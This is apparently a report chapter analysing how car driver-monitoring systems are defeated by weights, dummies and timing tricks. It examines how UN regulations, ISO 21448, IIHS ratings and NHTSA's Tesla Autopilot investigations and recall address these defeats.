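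The handbook gives the example of a terminal protected by a number that users choose themselves. In the worst case the number has four digits. The system forbids repeated digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7, or 5,040 possibilities, and 14 simple sequences such as 4567, which leaves 5,026. An attacker can try five numbers every five minutes without locking the terminal, so finding the number takes 2,513 minutes on average, or about 42 hours. A layman can do this within days, with standard equipment and no inside knowledge. The handbook gives the attack 1 point, though by its own table "easy" access should add another. The protection is very weak under either score.

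The handbook assigns no separate points for an attacker's motivation. It says that a highly motivated attacker will probably acquire more skill and better equipment, but that the probability of an attack is hard to derive from motivation except at the extremes. Developers consider motivation earlier, when they decide which band of attacker the product has to withstand.

The points are also less exact than they look. Common Criteria states that the values are "not mathematically proven" and that evaluators may need to adjust them for a particular technology. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, makes such an adjustment and has a separate entry for the samples an attacker needs. Weaknesses can also combine, making a product easier to break than the high scores for individual attacks suggest.

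### Scoring a trick against a cabin camera

The same table can score an attack on a driver monitor. In an invented example, a car's cabin camera checks that the driver's eyes move and blink naturally, so a plain doll's head no longer fools it. An engineer who owns such a car spends six weeks building an attachment that does fool it, using a confidential service document and some laboratory equipment. The engineer then sells copies online.

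| Factor | The engineer | Points | A buyer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six weeks | 7 | A few minutes | 0 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Layman | 0 |
| Knowledge | Restricted | 3 | Public | 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited, own car | 0 | Unlimited, own car | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | Standard, bought online | 0 |
| **Total** | **High** | **20** | **Basic** | **0** |

On the day before the first sale, the camera could pass as resistant to attackers of Moderate potential, but a day later an evaluator would have to fail it at every level. A score based only on the inventor's effort is therefore a poor measure of what ordinary drivers can do. The handbook anticipates this problem, noting that people create attack tools that need little expertise and distribute them freely on the internet.

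Two competent evaluators could also easily disagree about whether the engineer is expert or only proficient. If the evaluator rated the engineer proficient, the total would fall from 20 to 17, and the camera would not even pass as resistant to Moderate attackers.

Opportunity gets no points in either column because the attacker owns the product. A car owner can experiment in the garage for months, without the guards or colleagues who might interrupt an attack on an office terminal. Opportunity is also the factor the carmaker can most easily change after the attachment goes on sale. If the car's software can recognise the attachment and switch off driver assistance, the buyer no longer has unlimited, undetected access. A software update might also stop existing attachments from working and force the engineer to start again, which would restore some of the points for time and expertise until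 the next version appears.

### How long a result stays true

A test result covers only the attacks known when the laboratory did its work. For IT products, it can become outdated within weeks. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) tells evaluators to repeat their search of public vulnerability databases if they last searched 30 days or more before the final version of the certifier's report on the evaluation. The repeated search still does not cover vulnerabilities discovered after certification. A car may stay on the road for 15 years, and if its driver monitor passes a test with weights and photographs in the first year, that result does not show whether the monitor can resist a device invented in the fifth.

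Child-resistant caps stay hard to defeat for much longer. Each new group of four-year-olds starts with almost no knowledge of them, and a child who works out a cap in one town doesn't teach children in another. Children learn to open the caps mainly by watching adults. The test accounts for this by including a demonstration, after which the pass mark falls from 85% to 80%.

An adult who defeats a device can show others how to do it. Suppose a laboratory tested a driver monitor like a medicine bottle, by giving each of 200 drivers ten minutes to fool it. If 40 succeeded, the monitor would pass with 80%, but one of the 40 could then post a video that taught the other 160 the method. The share of people who fail on their own is a sensible measure when they can't learn from one another. For adults who can, a better measure is the effort needed for the easiest known attack, and the laboratory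 should score that attack again whenever it becomes easier to copy.

A child in the test also has less reason to persist than an adult who has decided to defeat a safety feature. The child tries because a stranger asked, gets no reward and stops after ten minutes. A driver who wants to watch films on the way to work can spend months trying to fool the car's driver monitor, order a device to do it and ask strangers for advice. No cap could keep out someone that determined, and the Commission requires that nine in ten older adults be able to open the package within five minutes. The package works because the person it must stop is much less capable than the people it must let through. A driver monitor has no such advantage, because the person who fools it one day may be an attentive driver it should leave alone the next.

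A resistance test helps to estimate the success rate, *s0* or *s1*, in the formula for the value of a countermeasure, but not the share of users who attempt a defeat. A plain doll's head would score close to 0 points against a camera that accepts it, yet most drivers never buy one. A regulator that considered only the score might require an expensive camera to stop a rare practice. A carmaker might also ignore a trick that could spread in a week if it considered only how rare the practice is now.

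The tests for safes, engines and IT products have no real counterpart to the older adults who test medicine bottles. The nearest is a check by Common Criteria evaluators that a product's instructions aren't "unduly onerous", but it has no panel of users and no pass mark. A driver-monitoring camera could get a very high score by treating every pair of sunglasses as an attack. To catch this, a laboratory could test the camera on attentive drivers of different ages, with and without glasses, by day and by night, and limit how many of them it may interrupt.

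## Driver monitoring: how it is defeated and what standards demand

A driver monitor measures signals that usually accompany attention, such as a hand on the wheel or eyes pointed at the road, because it can't measure attention directly. A driver can defeat it by supplying those signals without paying attention. Regulators have become much more exact about which signals a car must measure and how soon it must warn the driver, but they are still vague about drivers who fake the signals on purpose.

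### What each sensor infers

The cheapest method uses a torque sensor in the steering. A hand resting on the rim adds a small, irregular turning force, which the software treats as evidence of a hand. On a straight road, a driver with a light grip may add too little force to register and get a pointless reminder. A weight on the rim also adds enough force to register as a hand. Mütze (2024), the automation expert of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, remarks in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* that in some cars a driver intent on misuse needs only a weight.

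A capacitive steering wheel has a conductive layer under its covering, and the layer's electrical properties change when skin comes close. It can detect a light grip that a torque sensor would miss, so it should give fewer false reminders to drivers who are holding the wheel. It is also harder to defeat with an ordinary weight. But the sensor responds to anything with roughly the same electrical properties as a hand, and detecting a real hand doesn't show where the driver is looking.

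Cameras measure attention more directly. The software finds the driver's face and estimates which way the head points and, if it can see the pupils, which way the eyes point. It then checks whether that direction falls within the area a driver ought to be watching. This fails when the camera has a poor view of the eyes, or when an object looks enough like a face for the software to accept it as one. It also fails when an ordinary driver stares at the road and thinks about something else. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where governments negotiate vehicle rules. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the main international rule on driver assistance, acknowledges that monitors cannot yet directly assess "cognitive disengagement".

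Cars may also check that the driver's belt is fastened, but a belt can be buckled with nobody in it. In 2021 Consumer Reports showed on a closed track that a Tesla Model Y would drive with the driver's seat empty, the belt buckled and a weight hung on the steering wheel. Mütze refers to a video of American cars in which most of the systems that check for hands on the wheel also worked with nobody in the driver's seat.

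Combining sensors makes deception harder because the driver has to fake two signals and the car can compare them. A driver's hands make small corrections as the road bends. If the wheel sensor registers a perfectly steady pull for ten minutes while the camera shows the driver's head turned towards the passenger, the software can reasonably treat the pull as suspect. Machine makers use the same kind of plausibility check on guard switches.

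### From the first warning to the lock-out

After detecting a lapse, the car typically shows a message, adds a sound or a vibration, and finally slows down or switches the assistance off. Some cars then keep it off for the rest of the trip.

Europe's older rule, UN Regulation 79, required a check only for hands on the wheel. As Mütze describes it, the rule let a car drive itself for a full minute, or two kilometres at 120 km/h, before the system had to switch off. Regulation 171, which entered into force in September 2024 and will eventually replace the older rule for these systems, requires the car to monitor both hands and eyes. The table gives the latest time each step may occur, counted from when the driver lets go or looks away. The limits in Regulation 171 apply above 10 km/h.

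| Step | Regulation 79, hands off | Regulation 171, hands off but eyes on the road | Regulation 171, eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 15 s | 10 s | 5 s |
| Stronger warning, with sound or vibration | 30 s | 20 s | 8 s |
| Order to take control | None | None | 13 s |
| Last resort | 60 s, system switches off | 30 s, car begins a safe stop | 18 s, car begins a safe stop |

If the camera can't confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road, the first hands-on warning must come after 5 seconds instead of 10. Under the older rule, the car's last resort was to stop steering, even if the driver had fallen asleep. Regulation 171 requires the car to bring itself to a safe stop, and on a highway some cars must also be able to move to a slower or emergency lane first.

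At 120 km/h, a car still travels 600 metres in eighteen seconds. Mütze objects most to the five seconds before the first warning. He cites a 2006 study of everyday driving, in which glances away from the road of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. ETSC wanted the first warning after 3.5 seconds, or preferably two, but did not get it. At ETSC's suggestion, however, the regulation does not count the dashboard as somewhere a driver may safely keep looking. Many drivers mount a phone there, and carmakers put navigation and music controls on the same screen as driving information.

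### Three drivers who send the same signal

Three kinds of driver can get past a monitor, and the time limits affect them very differently.

Inattentive drivers aren't thinking about the monitor. They are common, and driver assistance seems to make more of them. In research that Mütze summarises, drivers experienced with these systems were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the assistance on as when driving manually. In another study, the longer drivers had used the system, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. A warning helps inattentive drivers because they respond by looking up, and an earlier warning reduces the time they spend looking away from the road.

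A driver who games the timing has learned how long the car will wait and gives the required response just before the deadline. The IIHS volunteers who got used to Tesla's reminders within a month are the best-documented example, although some of them may hardly have noticed they were doing it. Gaming needs no equipment and is hard to distinguish from a series of innocent lapses. A shorter time limit makes it more tiresome but doesn't prevent it.

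A driver who installs a device, such as a steering-wheel weight or a doll's head, never gets a warning, because the monitor receives a good signal the whole time. Halving every time limit in the table would therefore not stop these devices. Stopping them depends on whether the monitor can tell a person from an imitation.

### What Regulation 171 asks of the carmaker

The one-sentence clause on misuse requires the manufacturer to take "effective measures to guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse by the driver" and against "unauthorized modification of the system's software and hardware components".

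In a presentation on the planned regulation, Bocharov (2021) listed a stricter principle than the one adopted, that a system "must prevent reasonably foreseeable risks of driver misuse or abuse". The introduction to the adopted text says only that systems "shall aim to prevent" those risks. The weaker wording is deliberate, since the regulation uses "shall aim to" for requirements that a system may not always be able to meet. A carmaker that falls short of such a requirement must show the authority why, and how the system is still free of unreasonable risk. The clause on misuse uses the stronger "shall", but it requires carmakers to take measures without requiring that those measures succeed. The word "effective" rules out measures that do nothing, though the clause gives no figure for how effective they must be.

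The clause also leaves out "abuse", which the introduction mentions alongside misuse, and the regulation defines neither word. A carmaker would have a weak argument that hanging a weight on the wheel is abuse and so falls outside the clause. The practice is misuse by the driver in the ordinary sense of the words, and after years of publicity no carmaker could call it unforeseeable. Reprogramming the car to ignore the camera would be "unauthorized modification", but using a weight or a doll's head probably isn't, because neither changes the car's hardware or software.

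The approval authority checks all this largely through the manufacturer's own analysis. The manufacturer has to describe its measures against misuse and tampering and supply evidence that its monitoring and warnings work. The authority then checks whether the analysis considered foreseeable misuse and "intentional modification of the system", and must also test a number of scenarios to verify that the monitor works effectively. But the clause does not specify any device that the monitor must withstand or any minimum time, skill or cost for defeating it, so two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same camera. The attack-potential scores used for IT products would give them a common scale.

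Other clauses deal with particular ways round the monitor:

- **An empty seat.** The system may become active only if the driver is in the driver's seat with the belt fastened. It must also be able to monitor the driver.
- **A blocked camera.** The car must detect failures that affect safe operation, such as a blocked sensor. While it temporarily can't tell where the driver is looking, it must not steer out of its lane.
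- **Quick glances.** The manufacturer must have a strategy for drivers who look away briefly again and again. The regulation suggests requiring a longer look at the road before the timer resets, or warning such drivers immediately.
- **Ignored warnings.** If the driver's inattention makes the car begin a safe stop more than once, the system must refuse to switch on again until the next time the car is started.

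The clause on quick glances is meant to stop drivers from gaming the camera. A look at the road may count as renewed attention after only 200 milliseconds, so without the clause, a driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and up for 0.2 would see the road for 4% of the trip and never get a warning. The regulation requires carmakers to account for this pattern but lets them decide how many glances are too many. It has no similar clause for brief touches of the wheel, although a driver who relies on those must still pass the camera check.

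The lock-out is easier to avoid. A driver who looks up at the twelfth second every time, after the loud warning but before the order to take control, never makes the car begin a stop. The carmaker may count these late responses and lock the driver out sooner, but the regulation's explicit minimum doesn't require this. The Tesla in the IIHS experiment was stricter and locked the driver out after one ignored sequence of alarms.

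Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must report to the authority at least once a year on the crashes it knows of and the number of times cars began a safe stop because the driver was unresponsive. That number is useful for spotting inattentive drivers, but it is misleading about defeat devices, because a car with a convincing fake in front of the camera, such as a doll's head, never begins such a stop. If many owners used these devices, the number would fall and the monitor would seem to be working better.

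### Taking the hands off the wheel

Regulation 171 originally required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but governments have since relaxed this. The first set of amendments allowed systems that omit requests to hold the wheel and systems that start manoeuvres themselves, according to *UN R171* (2024) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. A second set followed in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Cars may now overtake without the driver's confirmation on all roads, including city streets, but the driver's hands may be off the wheel only on motorways, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026).

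When the working group discussed the second set of amendments in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the chair of the drafting group replied that each set of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. That reply doesn't answer whether such evidence exists. Norway welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but feared that hands-off driving would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

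China had a practical reason to ask, because it was developing its own national standard for these systems and following the UN regulation closely.

In May, the dispute continued over "highway-like roads". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), a proposal from April would let cars travelling at up to 130 km/h on such roads omit hands-on requests. Norway asked what the safety benefit would be, and China objected that the concept did not fit its road classification. The working group amended the proposal and sent it for a vote in November 2026.

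A car that checks both the driver's hands and eyes can compare two signals. In hands-off driving, the camera provides most of the evidence that the driver is paying attention, so a driver who fools the camera defeats nearly the whole monitor. ETSC's complaint is about drivers who aren't trying to fool the monitor, since looking towards the road does not guarantee that they are ready to act.

On the other hand, a driver who may legally let go of the wheel has no reason to hang a weight on it, just as a lathe operator who can polish with the door closed has no reason to defeat the guard. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harder the camera is to fool than the wheel sensor, and on how many drivers only wanted to rest their arms. Drivers who wanted to watch a film still have a reason to try to fool the camera.

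### When the driver is allowed to look away

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system. On roads where it works, the car drives and the driver may do something else, but must take over when asked. The monitor therefore checks that the driver is available rather than attentive, which means in the seat, belted and awake enough to respond. The car must have detected at least two separate signs of availability in the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of the controls. This makes a crude dummy much less useful, because facing forwards is not enough.

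Like Regulation 171, Regulation 157 requires the manufacturer to guard against foreseeable misuse and tampering. Its 2026 changes mostly concern other matters. GlobalAutoRegs' *FADS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) lists Regulation 157 among a dozen regulations that governments were adapting to automated driving systems. The UN forum also adopted a separate regulation for these systems in June.

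A driver who wants to watch a film has a reason to defeat the monitor in a Level 2 car but not in a Level 3 car, where watching is permitted. At Level 3, the remaining reasons are mainly to sleep or to leave the seat. Fewer drivers may want to do that, but those who succeed are in more danger when they have to take over, because they need longer to respond than someone looking at a screen.

### What ISO 21448 means by misuse

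Carmakers also follow ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken. Engineers call this subject the safety of the intended functionality. Typical examples are a camera that can't see lane markings in the rain and a driver who still relies on the camera in those conditions.

*Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (Patel, Jung and Cakir, 2025) explains that the standard defines misuse as use in a way the manufacturer did not intend, which is broad enough to include using a doll's head to defeat driver monitoring. *Simulation-based application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (Patel and Jung, 2025) adds that the standard distinguishes direct misuse, which can trigger hazardous behaviour by the system, from indirect misuse, which makes a hazard harder to control or a crash more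 severe. A driver who misunderstands a motorway system's limits and switches it on in conditions it can't handle commits direct misuse. A tired or distracted driver commits indirect misuse, because the car would have made its mistake anyway but the driver wasn't ready to correct it.

The standard's scope is narrower than its definition because it excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. A driver who hangs a weight on the wheel in order to sleep on the motorway is a clear example. A driver who nudges the wheel every half minute is harder to classify, since the driver may be following the manual's instructions for responding to the reminder.

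ISO 21448's exclusion of deliberate misuse makes sense for engineers who have to finish a hazard analysis, because people could misuse a system on purpose in endless ways. But it makes compliance with the standard poor evidence that a carmaker has dealt with devices that defeat driver monitoring. Regulation 171 covers foreseeable misuse and does not exclude deliberate misuse, so a carmaker that copies its ISO analysis into its approval file may leave deliberate misuse unaddressed. In American recall law, the *Wheels* decision applies a third test, which is whether the manufacturer could expect the abuse.

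### Two simulator papers on foreseeable misuse

Patel and his co-authors also tried to test foreseeable misuse in a driving simulator, a fixed rig with a Logitech gaming wheel and pedals. The simulated car was highly automated, so its driver was allowed to do other things. The lane markings disappeared while the car was changing lanes on a two-lane, one-way highway. The car gave a warning at 6.04 seconds and a takeover request at 7.96 seconds. The driver took over by pressing a button on the wheel.

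The researchers counted a takeover as misuse if it took more than 1.77 seconds or if the driver then steered too much or too little. They counted leaving the lane as a hazard. The paper by Patel, Jung and Cakir demonstrates this method but doesn't evaluate it. Of the 50 test runs in Patel and Jung's paper, the driver kept control in 22 and the car left its lane in 28.

Individual runs suggest that a regulator who measures only reaction time can pass the wrong driver. One driver took over after 1.16 seconds, well within the limit, but turned the wheel by 32 degrees and left the lane 1.28 seconds later. Another took 2.27 seconds, which counted as misuse, but stayed in the lane.

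The paper's probabilities are not usable. Patel and Jung calculate that the probability of misjudgement after a prompt takeover that ended in a hazard is 1.67, but no probability can exceed 1. They divided 10 runs by 6, but a conditional probability has the smaller group on top. Swapping the numbers doesn't fully repair the results, because the same table lists 2 late takeovers that ended in a hazard and 8 that ended in a hazard and involved misjudgement, and the 8 should be a subset of the 2. The five counts in the table add up to 28, the number of hazards, so they may be five separate groups. If so, 16 hazards followed prompt takeovers and 12 followed late ones. Even then, we can't tell which kind is more dangerous without knowing how many of the 22 safe runs had prompt takeovers and how many had late ones. The paper also doesn't say how many people drove.

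The larger limitation is that the researchers use "misuse" to mean errors, such as responding half a second late to an alarm or oversteering in surprise. The experiments covered inattentive or startled drivers, and no test run involved a driver who tried to fool the system. A carmaker could therefore get a perfect score without learning whether weights or dummies would defeat its system.

### Ratings for buyers

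The United States and Canada do not apply the UN regulations, so American pressure on carmakers comes partly from ratings. In March 2024, IIHS, the insurers' institute behind the Tesla experiment, began rating the safeguards meant to help drivers use Level 2 systems appropriately, using the test protocol in IIHS (2024).

IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports that of the first 14 systems rated, none was good, one was acceptable (Lexus's Teammate), two were marginal (GM's Super Cruise and one of Nissan's systems) and 11 were poor (including Ford's BlueCruise and both of Tesla's systems). David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that most lacked adequate measures against misuse.

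To earn a good rating from IIHS, a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and hand position and escalate through several types of alert, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024). It must also not switch on if the driver is unbelted or has turned off automatic emergency braking or lane departure prevention. IIHS separately rated what each car does when the driver doesn't respond to the alerts. Only Super Cruise took all three steps IIHS wanted, and several cars took no emergency action.

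A system can therefore be good at one job and bad at another. Super Cruise handled an unresponsive driver best but was only marginal overall. The overall rating is a reasonable guide for a buyer who worries about drifting off on a long trip, but a weaker guide to how well a car would withstand a device that fools the monitoring. Monitoring both gaze and hands gives a cheating driver more to imitate, but a camera that detects a turned head perfectly can still accept a doll that faces forwards. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, also gives credit for driver monitoring in its star ratings. A bad score in either programme hurts the carmaker's sales or reputation but doesn't stop it from selling the car.

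Set side by side, the rules and tests look like this:

| Rule or test | Inattentive driver | Driver who games the timing | Driver who installs a device |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Time limits for hands and eyes | Response to repeated short glances; lock-out after a second safe stop | General duty to take effective measures |
| UN Regulation 157 | Checks that the driver is available | Two signs of availability every 30 seconds | General duty against misuse and tampering |
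| ISO 21448 | Included as misuse | Included unless it clearly violates the intended use | Excluded as feature abuse if the violation is clear |
| IIHS ratings | Gaze and hand monitoring, escalating alerts | Partly, through escalation and emergency action | Indirectly, by requiring more than one signal |
| Patel and Jung | Late or clumsy takeovers | Not tested | Not tested |

Regulation 171 sets exact time limits for driver inattention but only a general requirement to guard against devices that defeat the monitoring. This is partly because a tester can easily stage inattention by looking away and timing the system's response. To test against devices, a laboratory has to choose which ones to try, and that selection becomes outdated as new ones appear.

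### The price of a stricter monitor

Carmakers have a serious objection to stricter monitors. More sensitive monitors also raise more false alarms, and annoyed drivers may switch the system off or look for a way to defeat it.

Because drivers are attentive most of the time, a small increase in the rate of false alarms can produce many more false warnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor judges the driver every ten seconds, or 360 times an hour, and that the driver is inattentive at 18 of those checks. The monitor detects 90% of the lapses and wrongly flags 1% of the attentive moments, so it gives about 16 justified warnings and 3 false ones an hour. The carmaker then makes it more sensitive, so that it detects 95% of the lapses but wrongly flags 5% of the attentive moments. It now gives about 17 justified warnings and 17 false ones an hour. The driver gets one more useful warning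 an hour and 14 more useless ones, and learns that about half the warnings are false.

Something like this may have happened in the IIHS experiment, where about half of the warnings came while the driver had a hand on the wheel. Those warnings would have felt false to the driver, though not all of them were, since a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone.

Drivers may respond to a strict monitor by switching the assistance off, which Regulation 171 requires them to be able to do at any time. They then have to steer, which may not make them less safe. Mütze thinks it unclear whether systems that continuously steer and control speed prevent any crashes, and notes that people often call them comfort systems. If he is right, a strict monitor that persuades some people to drive for themselves does little harm, though the carmaker may lose a selling point. Turning off a distraction warning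 that also works in manual driving is different, because the driver keeps driving as before but without the warning. The UN forum made these warnings the subject of another regulation in 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*.

The worst outcome is a driver who keeps the assistance on and buys a device to defeat the monitoring. The evidence that annoyance leads people to defeat safety features is stronger for machine guards than for cars, because surveys have at least asked machine operators for their reasons. Annoyance seems a plausible cause in cars too, but carmakers have an interest in exaggerating its effect, since the cheapest monitor is also the least annoying.

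Carmakers can also reduce false alarms. Regulation 171 already lets the car wait up to five seconds longer before prompting the driver to hold the wheel if the camera confirms that the driver is watching the road. This gives attentive drivers fewer reminders without giving inattentive drivers more time. Mütze argues that if a driver needs more than two seconds to read a dashboard message, the carmaker should redesign the message rather than relax the monitor.

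The choice is harder when the camera can't read a driver's eyes. Mütze doubts that monitors work equally well for all people in all conditions. A driver whose glasses or eyes interfere with the camera could get false alarms on every trip, and would then have as constant a reason to defeat the monitor as a machine operator whose view is blocked by a guard. Regulation 171 allows the monitor to use head position when it can't determine gaze. This prevents false alarms for drivers in sunglasses, but it also makes the monitor easier to fool with a doll's head.

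## The Autopilot investigations and the trade in defeat devices

The United States has no equivalent of Regulation 171, so NHTSA has dealt with weak driver monitoring mainly by investigating cars for defects. It closed the first of its two investigations of Tesla's Autopilot in January 2017 without identifying a defect. The second led Tesla to recall about 2.03 million cars in December 2023, including the models from the first investigation. The *Wheels* rule, under which foreseeable abuse counts towards a defect, applied throughout, but the kind of evidence NHTSA looked for and the amount available changed.

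### The first investigation

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. The Tesla's driver, who had neither braked nor steered, died. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the closing report of investigation PE16007, estimates that an attentive driver could have seen the truck for at least seven seconds before the crash.

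NHTSA first asked whether the car's systems had worked as designed, and decided that they had. Carmakers had developed automatic emergency braking to prevent rear-end collisions, and none of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA surveyed had designed their systems to brake for crossing traffic. Autopilot needed an attentive driver, and Tesla had said so in the manual and on the car's screen.

NHTSA then considered misuse, citing *Wheels*. In a General Motors study of similar systems, most glances away from the road lasted three seconds or less. Most of the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed had also developed within three or four seconds. NHTSA called distractions of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable". It ordered Tesla to list the kinds of misuse its engineers had considered. The engineers had considered drivers who stopped paying attention, fell asleep or became incapacitated, and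 had tested safeguards. In September 2016, during the investigation, Tesla also added the "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive if the driver ignored the warnings. NHTSA concluded that Tesla appeared to have addressed the unreasonable risk.

That conclusion rested heavily on Tesla's design process. Engineers can consider a sleeping driver, test a safeguard and still choose one that doesn't work well. NHTSA had one measure of results: crashes per mile that set off airbags fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed its automatic steering. But that figure covered all driving, whether or not Autopilot was on. NHTSA identified no "defect trend", but added that this was not a finding that no defect exists, and told manufacturers to design "with the inattentive driver in mind".

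### The NTSB's recommendations

The NTSB investigated the same crash and was more critical of the design. In September 2017 it found that Autopilot had allowed the driver to disengage for long periods, and that turning force on the steering wheel was a poor measure of attention. It recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers confine these systems to the roads they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether the driver is engaged.

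The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them. By February 2020, when it completed its investigation of Walter Huang's death in California, the other five carmakers had replied to the recommendations and Tesla had not. The NTSB then asked NHTSA to evaluate whether Autopilot's limitations, foreseeable misuse and the ability to use the system on unsuitable roads created an unreasonable risk. It also asked for performance standards for driver monitoring.

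### What NHTSA found the second time

In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation into eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. It widened the investigation in June 2022 under the number EA22002 and closed it in April 2024. By then it had reviewed 956 crashes, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). The agency set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated.

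In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In another 145, the car lost grip on a wet or slippery road. In the other 111, the driver had turned the wheel hard enough to switch off the automatic steering, apparently without realising it, and the car left the road. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse "played an apparent role".

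NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains how the investigators judged drivers' attention. For 109 of the frontal crashes, they could measure how long the hazard had been visible. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's reaction, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

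These drivers had met Tesla's monitoring criteria and crashed anyway. In 2024, NHTSA treated this as evidence that the design was inadequate, although by the reasoning of 2017 it would have shown that the monitor was performing as designed.

| | PE16007, closed 2017 | EA22002, closed 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars covered | 43,781 | 2,031,220 |
| Main question | Did the systems perform as designed, and had Tesla considered misuse? | Did the controls keep drivers attentive? |
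| Long lapses | More than 7 seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable" | Hazard visible for 5 seconds or more in 59 of 109 frontal crashes |
| Crash rates | Almost 40% lower after installation | Too uncertain because of gaps in Tesla's data |
| Result | No defect trend identified | Recall |

The investigators also compared Autopilot with other carmakers' systems, and NHTSA called Tesla "an industry outlier". When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, while the other systems tested paused and then resumed. NHTSA thought this discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. It also criticised the name "Autopilot", but it mainly objected that Tesla had combined weak monitoring with a system that placed few limits on drivers.

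These crashes can't show how many crashes the same drivers would have had without Autopilot. Tesla's records were of little help, because the company mostly received data on crashes in which an airbag or similar device had deployed, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Hindsight may also bias investigators, who know when they watch a video that a crash is coming. That is a reasonable objection for the cases in which the hazard was visible for two or three seconds, but a weak one for the 19 in which it was visible for ten or more.

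### The recall

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in October 2023, and Tesla filed for a recall on 12 December. Tesla's filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (NHTSA, 2023), describes the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation. The recall shows what NHTSA will press a carmaker to do, but no court reviewed the agency's reasoning. A jury did consider Autopilot's design in a private lawsuit, *Benavides v. Tesla*.

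The remedy was a software update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

- An optional setting lets drivers start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this setting, a driver who accidentally overrides the steering also cancels the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably.
- The car demands more attention when it approaches traffic lights and similar controls off the highway.
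- It monitors the driver more closely just after Autopilot starts.
- Drivers lose Autopilot for a week after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether the cabin camera is available.
- Warnings are larger and, on two models, higher on the screen.

Because Tesla could send the update over the air, it reached a far larger share of owners than older recalls did. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) puts the total at 2,007,492 cars by January 2026, or 98.8% of those recalled. *Wheels* cites a rate of 75% for free repairs.

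### Why NHTSA doubted the remedy

On the day it closed EA22002, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, to examine whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that had the update. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved lost grip and five involved an accidental override, so all three earlier patterns continued.

Twenty crashes among some two million cars don't show that the remedy failed, because no recall prevents every crash. To judge the remedy, NHTSA would have to know how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot and how often they had crashed before the recall. It asked Tesla for the mileage, by month before the recall and by week afterwards, and for details of each crash.

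NHTSA's objections to the design of the remedy don't depend on crash counts. Owners of existing cars had to find the one-pull setting in a menu and switch it on, and NHTSA's testers could change it back while driving. A driver who is confused about whether the automated steering is on is unlikely to have looked for a setting that reduces the confusion. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after releasing it, so NHTSA asked how permanent the remedy was.

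The agency's test centre then obscured the cabin camera, compared cars before and after the update, and found no difference in when the warnings began. The update may have improved monitoring when the camera had a clear view, but a driver who covered the camera with tape was apparently no more likely to get an early warning than before the recall.

Koopman told Transport Topics that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy to see what they could get away with" (*NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*). The opt-in setting supports his view, though the week-long suspension was stricter than losing Autopilot for one drive.

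The query still appears to be open more than two years later, and NHTSA has published little about its progress. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire first response, so there is no public version. NHTSA then gave Tesla until 4 September 2024 to send the remaining attachments about updates that Tesla had left out of the recall (NHTSA, 2024).

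### Inattention or circumvention?

Almost everything in these files concerns drivers who weren't trying to defeat a safety feature. They were distracted, mistaken about whether automated steering was on, or using Autopilot in conditions it wasn't meant for. Neither closing report describes a driver with a weight on the wheel. Some of the 467 crashes may have involved one, since a weight also satisfies the monitoring criteria, but NHTSA doesn't say so, and its conclusions didn't depend on it.

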